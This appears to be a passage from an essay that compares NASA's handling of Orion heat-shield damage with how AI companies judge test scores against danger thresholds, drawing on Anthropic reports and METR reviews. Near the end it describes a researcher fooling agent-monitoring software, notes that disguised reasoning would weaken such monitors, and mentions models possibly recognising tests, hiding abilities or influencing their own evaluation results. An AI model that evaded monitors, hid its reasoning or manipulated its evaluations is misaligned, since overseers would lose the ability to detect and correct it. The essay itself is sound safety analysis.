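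NASA first tried the block design on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon that ended on 11 December 2022. NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) that charred Avcoat had cracked and broken off in fragments in more than 100 places. Some of the holes were more than an inch deep, according to a press report reprinted in *Raumfahrt*.

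Orion is a less clear-cut case than the O-rings or the foam, because its designers intended the heat shield to lose material, though not in chunks. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that the shield might not protect the crew if this happened again, and that the fragments were big enough to have made a parachute fail if they had hit it.

Three of the four bolts connecting the capsule to the rest of the spacecraft had also melted more than expected. Engineers found an error in the model they had used to predict the melting. The corrected model indicated that the melting exceeded what Orion was designed to withstand. Melting beyond that limit could let hot gas get behind the heat shield and destroy the capsule. For the next flight, NASA slightly modified the bolts and added insulation around them.

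### Why the ground tests missed it

NASA announced the cause of the char loss in December 2024. Orion had used a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere, rising again and then making its final descent, which let it fly farther to reach its landing site. During the rise, the outside of the shield heated more slowly, but heat already inside kept turning Avcoat into gas. Most of the Avcoat was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the material cracked.

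Before Artemis I, engineers had tested the skip on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than Orion experienced in flight. The extra heat quickly formed a porous layer of char, which let the gas escape. The milder heating in flight did more damage. The engineers had some reason to trust the test results, because a hotter test is normally a harder one.

The evidence for this explanation is good. NASA took about 200 samples from the shield and carried out 121 heating tests. Engineers improved an arc jet, a facility that blasts material with extremely hot gas, to match the flight more closely, and then reproduced the cracking in it. They also found that the few naturally porous areas of the Artemis I shield had neither cracked nor lost char. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, reviewed the work for three months and agreed about the cause.

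### A new path for the old shield

Once NASA knew the cause, it decided to make the Avcoat more porous for Artemis III and later flights. Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with a crew, would keep its existing heat shield and take a different path through the atmosphere.

The existing Artemis II heat shield was, by NASA's own explanation, slightly worse than the damaged Artemis I shield. Wattles (2026), in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*, reported that about 6 percent of the Artemis I shield's surface was porous and none of the Artemis II shield's was. NASA had made that change before Artemis I flew, before it knew that porous Avcoat was better.

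Crews had also installed the Artemis II shield before Artemis I flew. Replacing it might have delayed the mission by a year or more, according to The Space Review's *Artemis reentry*. NASA argued that a new manufacturing process would introduce its own uncertainties. Pam Melroy, who had overseen the investigation as deputy administrator, said program managers sometimes have to weigh cost, schedule and performance against each other.

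On the new path, Orion would rise much less between its two periods of heating. NASA limited the distance it could fly after entering the atmosphere to 1,775 nautical miles, which ruled out about half of each launch window. The aim was to cut the shield's time at high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, according to *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026). But in May 2024, the NASA Office of Inspector General had warned that a new path could worsen the char loss or introduce new failures.

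NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in January 2026 that the change had "regained margin to safety". The agency's December 2024 explanation gives no figure for how much Avcoat Orion could lose before the crew was in danger, so nobody could calculate a safety factor from it. NASA did say that the cabin on Artemis I had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit and that a crew would have been safe. By itself, this was the same kind of reassurance Shuttle managers had taken from safe landings.

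A better argument came from testing what would happen if NASA's analysis was wrong. Engineers heated the structure underneath the Avcoat for periods of 10 seconds to 10 minutes, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Behind The Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, told Wattles that this structure had briefly survived re-entry temperatures in testing. Its designers had not meant it as a backup, just as nobody had meant the antenna plate under the missing tile on STS-27R to protect Atlantis, but this time engineers tested the protection before a crew might need it.

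### Camarda's case against flying

Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher and former astronaut who flew on STS-114, called the plan "crazy". His criticism focused on the Crack Indication Tool, a computer program NASA had used to judge whether the Avcoat would crack on different paths. Camarda said it relied on simplified assumptions and could predict only roughly when a crack would start, not how it would grow. He believed that if the shield failed, crack growth would be the cause. He wanted NASA to build a model that combined the outside heating with the changes inside the Avcoat.

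Flying a damaged part safely requires knowing how fast its cracks grow, so this was a serious objection. Dan Rasky, who had worked on heat shields at NASA for more than 30 years, also opposed the flight. He said that once large chunks start to come off, a vehicle is on the point of failure even if it survives, "like you're at the edge of the cliff on a foggy day."

Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, agreed that the tool could not predict crack growth. But its predictions had matched laboratory tests, and it had correctly reproduced the conditions that led to cracking on Artemis I. This partly answers the objection, because predicting when cracks start is useful if NASA can choose a path on which few start or they start too late to matter. It is much less useful if the new path causes unexpected cracks.

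The plan's supporters did not claim that the shield was sound. Olivas called it "a deviant heat shield" and expected it to crack. Scotti considered the risk moderate but had no strong fears for the crew. Hill said in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* that a couple of people on his review team had at first felt strongly that the shield was not good enough to fly, but that the depth of NASA's testing had persuaded the team.

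On 8 January 2026, Isaacman brought Camarda and Olivas together with NASA's engineers for more than three hours. Olivas had still had serious doubts about flying a crew, but the meeting satisfied him. Zimmerman reports in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* that Camarda was not satisfied. Isaacman had already accepted the plan to fly, so the meeting was mainly a chance to answer the critics. Still, they were able to question the people who had done the analysis, while the engineers worried about Columbia's wing never got to question Linda Ham.

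### What Artemis II showed

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. Six months later, NASA (2026) announced that the heat shield had performed as expected. The table combines NASA's findings, as reported by Marín and in EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026), with the earlier figures.

| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
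|---|---|---|
| Porous share of the shield's surface | About 6% | None |
| Time at high temperatures | About 20 minutes | About 13 minutes (planned) |
| Places where char broke off | 103 | 9 |
| Unexpected bolt erosion | 3 of 4 bolts | None seen |

Artemis II's safe return could not by itself have settled the dispute, because even a mission with a 1 in 20 risk of losing the crew would have a 95 percent chance of coming home. Artemis I had also returned safely, despite the heat shield damage that led to the dispute.

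The condition of the shield is much better evidence. If NASA was right about the trapped gas, a path with less of a skip should have caused less cracking, even in slightly less porous Avcoat. The number of places where char broke off fell by about 90%, which would be hard to explain if NASA had misunderstood the cause. However, the prediction was fairly loose and would also have fit a much worse result. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that NASA's Orion manager said before the landing that he expected some char loss.

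One flight also cannot show how the damage would vary between re-entries or how a large crack would grow. The result therefore supports NASA's explanation of the char loss more strongly than any particular estimate of the risk to the crew. Engineers were still examining samples and X-ray scans of the shield in October.

EconoTimes reported that NASA had changed the Artemis III shield to make the Avcoat blocks more uniform and more consistently porous. The new shield will also need its own evidence. But NASA did not treat the nine remaining marks as a reason to keep the old design, whereas Shuttle managers used the damage that one flight had survived to justify the next.

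### Starliner's thrusters

NASA was less careful with Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. Some of its thrusters had failed on uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022, and NASA and Boeing went ahead with a crewed test in June 2024 without proving why. Five thrusters then stopped working as the capsule approached the station with two astronauts aboard. The capsule docked, but NASA did not trust the thrusters enough to bring the astronauts home in it, and it landed empty that September. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation report that criticized the handling of the earlier faults. Engineers had tended to stop investigating before they found the underlying cause, and had either applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained.

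## 2023–2026: AI test results close to a danger threshold

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a policy on when a model's dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. No company had published such a policy before, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted their own. The companies wanted to decide how they would respond to a worrying test result before they had a finished model waiting for release.

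These policies describe capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's was the ability to do the entire job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A whole job is hard to test, so companies use shorter tasks as a stand-in. A model that fails these tasks is presumably well below the threshold, but passing them doesn't show whether a model has reached it.

### One score, two readings

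Because tests are imprecise, a company may leave a buffer between the score at which it acts and the score it considers dangerous. Suppose a company tests a model on 100 tasks and believes a model that can do 60 of them would be dangerous. It plans to add safeguards when a model completes 40. Ten points of the buffer allow for chance variation in the score, and the other ten allow for better tools that users might connect to the model.

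The model scores 58. A manager could say that this is below the threshold of 60. An engineer could answer that 18 of the 20 points of margin are gone, and that better tools might raise the score to 68.

The manager compares the score with the point of danger, much as Thiokol compared a burn of 0.090 inch with a test at 0.095. The engineer compares it with what the company had planned for. Using up the buffer is not in itself a failure if the company then adds the safeguards, just as an airline can find a crack at an inspection and replace the part. But if the company carries on and counts the last two points as its safety margin, the situation starts to resemble Feynman's cracked bridge.

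Anthropic's system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes how the company uses test scores to reach a decision. Staff tested versions from several stages of training, including some without the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and used the highest score any version achieved. Specialist teams reported on the results, and a separate internal group criticized the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

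Counting the highest score is a cautious rule. Thiokol's managers did roughly the opposite before Challenger's launch by leaving the deepest burns out of their ratio.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to call the model safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that Challenger was unsafe.

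Anthropic followed the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined whether the model could give enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need the stronger safeguards, but it applied them anyway. It used automated filters to block a narrow class of weapons-related requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. It said it might remove or adjust these protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

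OpenAI made a similar choice that July. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind used an explicit buffer for Gemini 2.5 Pro the same year. It judged that the model was below its threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had passed a lower "alert threshold". It said it was speeding up work on safeguards because a revised model might reach the main threshold within months.

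In these cases the developers treated doubt as a reason to act, which was easier because they could do so without holding back the product. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started preparing the safeguards when its best model did not yet need them, because it expected later models might. Thiokol, by contrast, had no new joint ready in January 1986, so the only cautious choice the night before the launch was to wait. The 2025 decisions are therefore good evidence that companies will use safeguards they have already built, but weaker evidence that they would delay a release.

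### Sixteen employees

By February 2026 Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out the research threshold, because Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the scores the company had set in advance as the limit for ruling it out. Anthropic decided that the model was still below the threshold, based mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex work and a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic had a sensible reason to discount the scores, because the tests used short tasks and a researcher's job requires months of coherent work. Boeing's engineers had a similar reason in 2003 to discount the Crater model's alarming prediction about Columbia's tiles. A cautious test can overstate the danger, but anyone who discounts its result needs other evidence that is at least as good.

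METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw the survey questions and was critical of them. According to its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at 1 percent.

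Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR expected the company to correct this.

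METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so anyone who had misunderstood the threshold in the other direction would not have heard from it. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, and one table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

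Scores also depended on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold. Some of the employees thought that with a powerful enough scaffold, the model might already be close to the threshold.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to basing the model's release on a staff survey after the formal tests had stopped working. He still thought the decision to release was probably correct and that other companies' systems were worse.

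METR also agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are better evidence than a run of safe Shuttle flights, because many users were presumably trying to get as much work out of the model as they could. But they came after the release, so they could not have justified the decision in February.

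Anthropic in effect said that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold while meeting much of what it had promised to do above it. In 2025 it had promised to prepare a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard its policy required above that threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, and it already had the required security in place. Shuttle managers had no comparable safeguard when they accepted O-ring erosion, apart from a backup ring they had officially stopped counting on.

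### Rulings by comparison

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 based its overall conclusion on a comparison with the company's most capable model. Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond that model's abilities, so it presumably added little new risk.

This reasoning is sound as long as the company judged the stronger model correctly. But each ruling can rest on the last, as happened with the Shuttle's "experience base", and a favorable comparison between a model and its predecessor does not show how far either is from the threshold.

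In its next full assessment, the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models still did not meet the threshold for extra safeguards on automated research, according to the trading platform Webull. But it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that scores were too high to show further improvement. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

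METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, reached a different view of the same models. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgments can be true, because companies set early warning thresholds to be crossed before the danger is high, but the warning is useful only if somebody acknowledges it at the time.

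### Testing time

Outside testers often have little time. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to it over 10 business days and tested it on five tasks to learn how much it might speed up AI research. METR said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Ten days may be enough to run five tasks, but it leaves little time to find out what a model can do with better tools. The doubled score on Opus 4.6 shows how much difference better tools can make. Short testing therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

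Anthropic's staff, also working "under time pressure", used Opus 4.6 to find and fix faults in the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could have used this access to influence its own results. It had found no sign of such aims, so it did not think this had happened, but it warned that teams with tight deadlines might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

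Reviews done after a release have more time but can fall behind new models. METR began its formal review of the February risk report on 6 March and published it in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. The August report covered models as of 15 July. When METR published its findings on the research section in November, it had already tested Opus 5.5. The Shuttle's reviewers had the same problem in 1985, when launches came faster than inspections of the used boosters.

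METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was more promising than judging each model at release. Company-wide assessments would at least include models that a company uses internally but has not released. Models could still improve between assessments, so each assessment would have to allow for some improvement before the next.

### Safe because it is not yet able

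In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

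Their review for METR was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had relied on limited ability before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew partly on the same reason to agree that earlier Claude models posed little risk. It is a perfectly good reason for a particular model, but improvement wears it away. A simple formula shows how:

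chance of catastrophe = chance the model tries × chance it is able to succeed × chance the safeguards miss it

Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 10 percent, 0.1 percent and 50 percent. Multiplied together, they give a risk of 1 in 20,000. If a later model can succeed 10 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 200. To return to the original risk, the company would have to improve its alignment training and safeguards enough to cut the new risk by a factor of 100.

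The safeguards may also depend on the models' limited ability. METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught the researcher if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. A model that needed less written reasoning, or disguised it, would weaken this protection.

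The pace of development determines how long the margin lasts. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months at the new one.

Shuttle managers could argue that the next flight would use much the same joint as the last. AI developers intend the next model to be more capable, so a clean record with earlier models is weaker evidence about its safety. METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident about sabotage by Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. That record was fair evidence about Opus 4.6 but much weaker evidence about its successors.

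### Rewriting the thresholds

The companies have also changed the thresholds and what they promise to do about them. In April 2025, OpenAI said in its updated *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying its other policies would handle that risk. That September, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

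Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. One reason Anthropic gave, quoted in *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, was that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. The company also introduced regular risk reports with outside review. Its announcement of the new version (Anthropic, 2026) described the changes as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

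Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed other safety decisions that had cost the company money. GovAI thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

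Anthropic kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. By the time of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The thresholds were ambiguous. People could reasonably disagree about what counted as doing an entry-level researcher's job, and an imprecise threshold is a poor basis for stopping a company's work. But Anthropic removed the stricter commitment in the same month that Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores meant to rule out the threshold. Ambiguity can also be a reason for more caution, as Anthropic had treated it in May 2025.

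### How far the comparison with the Shuttle holds

AI companies choose their own danger thresholds, and nothing physical happens when a model passes one. Harm would still require somebody to misuse the model or the model itself to act badly, and a company can make crossing the threshold much less dangerous by adding safeguards first. An O-ring, by contrast, will leak if too much of its rubber burns away, regardless of any written limit. The closest Shuttle equivalent to an AI threshold is probably the rule against shedding debris, which the Shuttle could violate by a wide margin without being lost.

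For the same reason, nobody can calculate a true safety factor for an AI model. In the invented example, dividing the danger threshold of 60 by the test score of 58 gives about 1.03, but the threshold is a judgment about where danger begins. AI companies also have no laboratory test of a catastrophe equivalent to the tests Thiokol could run on damaged O-rings.

Test scores are also harder to trust than the depth of a burn, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, and an O-ring could not. Among the limitations of its August report, Anthropic listed that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, might recognize tests more often than it believed, and might change suddenly as they grew larger. Most of these errors would make the danger look smaller than it is. Tests can also overstate the danger, for example when a model does well on short tasks but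 cannot keep a long project on course.

These differences make the comparison a weaker predictor of disaster, but they do not make the companies' reasoning safer. An AI developer needs a larger safety margin than an engineer measuring an O-ring, because the developer's danger point is uncertain, its product is changing and its test results may be too low.

### Learning or drift

Several writers have argued that AI companies are already drifting. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies were giving unreliable AI systems more freedom and mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. In 2026, Barkett and colleagues applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance more broadly to AI development.

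Anthropic's research rulings fit part of Vaughan's sequence. A warning appeared when tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Staff analyzed the warning and accepted the model, and a later ruling used a more capable model as its baseline. But unlike Shuttle managers, whose descriptions of foam and erosion generally became more comforting over the years, Anthropic reported lower confidence and higher risk over time, and let METR publish criticism of its reasoning.

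However, people can be candid about a risk without acting cautiously. Thiokol and Marshall were fairly candid about the seals at the August 1985 briefing, and the flights continued. A company giving something up for safety would be better evidence against drift. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents involving misaligned models. The companies apparently treated those incidents as warnings, which people in the near-miss experiments often failed to do.

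The timing of a revision helps show whether a company has learned something or only changed the threshold so its next model would pass. A revision is more credible if it comes before anyone has tested the model it will apply to than if it follows a high score. The company should also have new evidence for the change. NASA had such evidence when it changed Orion's path, but not when it accepted the foam loss on STS-50. For AI, the evidence might be an experiment showing that models with a certain score still cannot help a novice make a weapon.

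A company could also apply its old and new rules to the same models and publish both results. A new rule that is only clearer should sometimes be stricter than the old one. If, whenever the two disagree, the new rule permits a release that the old one would have delayed, drift is the more likely explanation. Before testing the next model, the company could write down which result would make it delay release, so that nobody decides what is acceptable after seeing the score.

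Outsiders can run these checks only if they can see the evidence. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards cannot develop while companies rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors, which may well be true. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.
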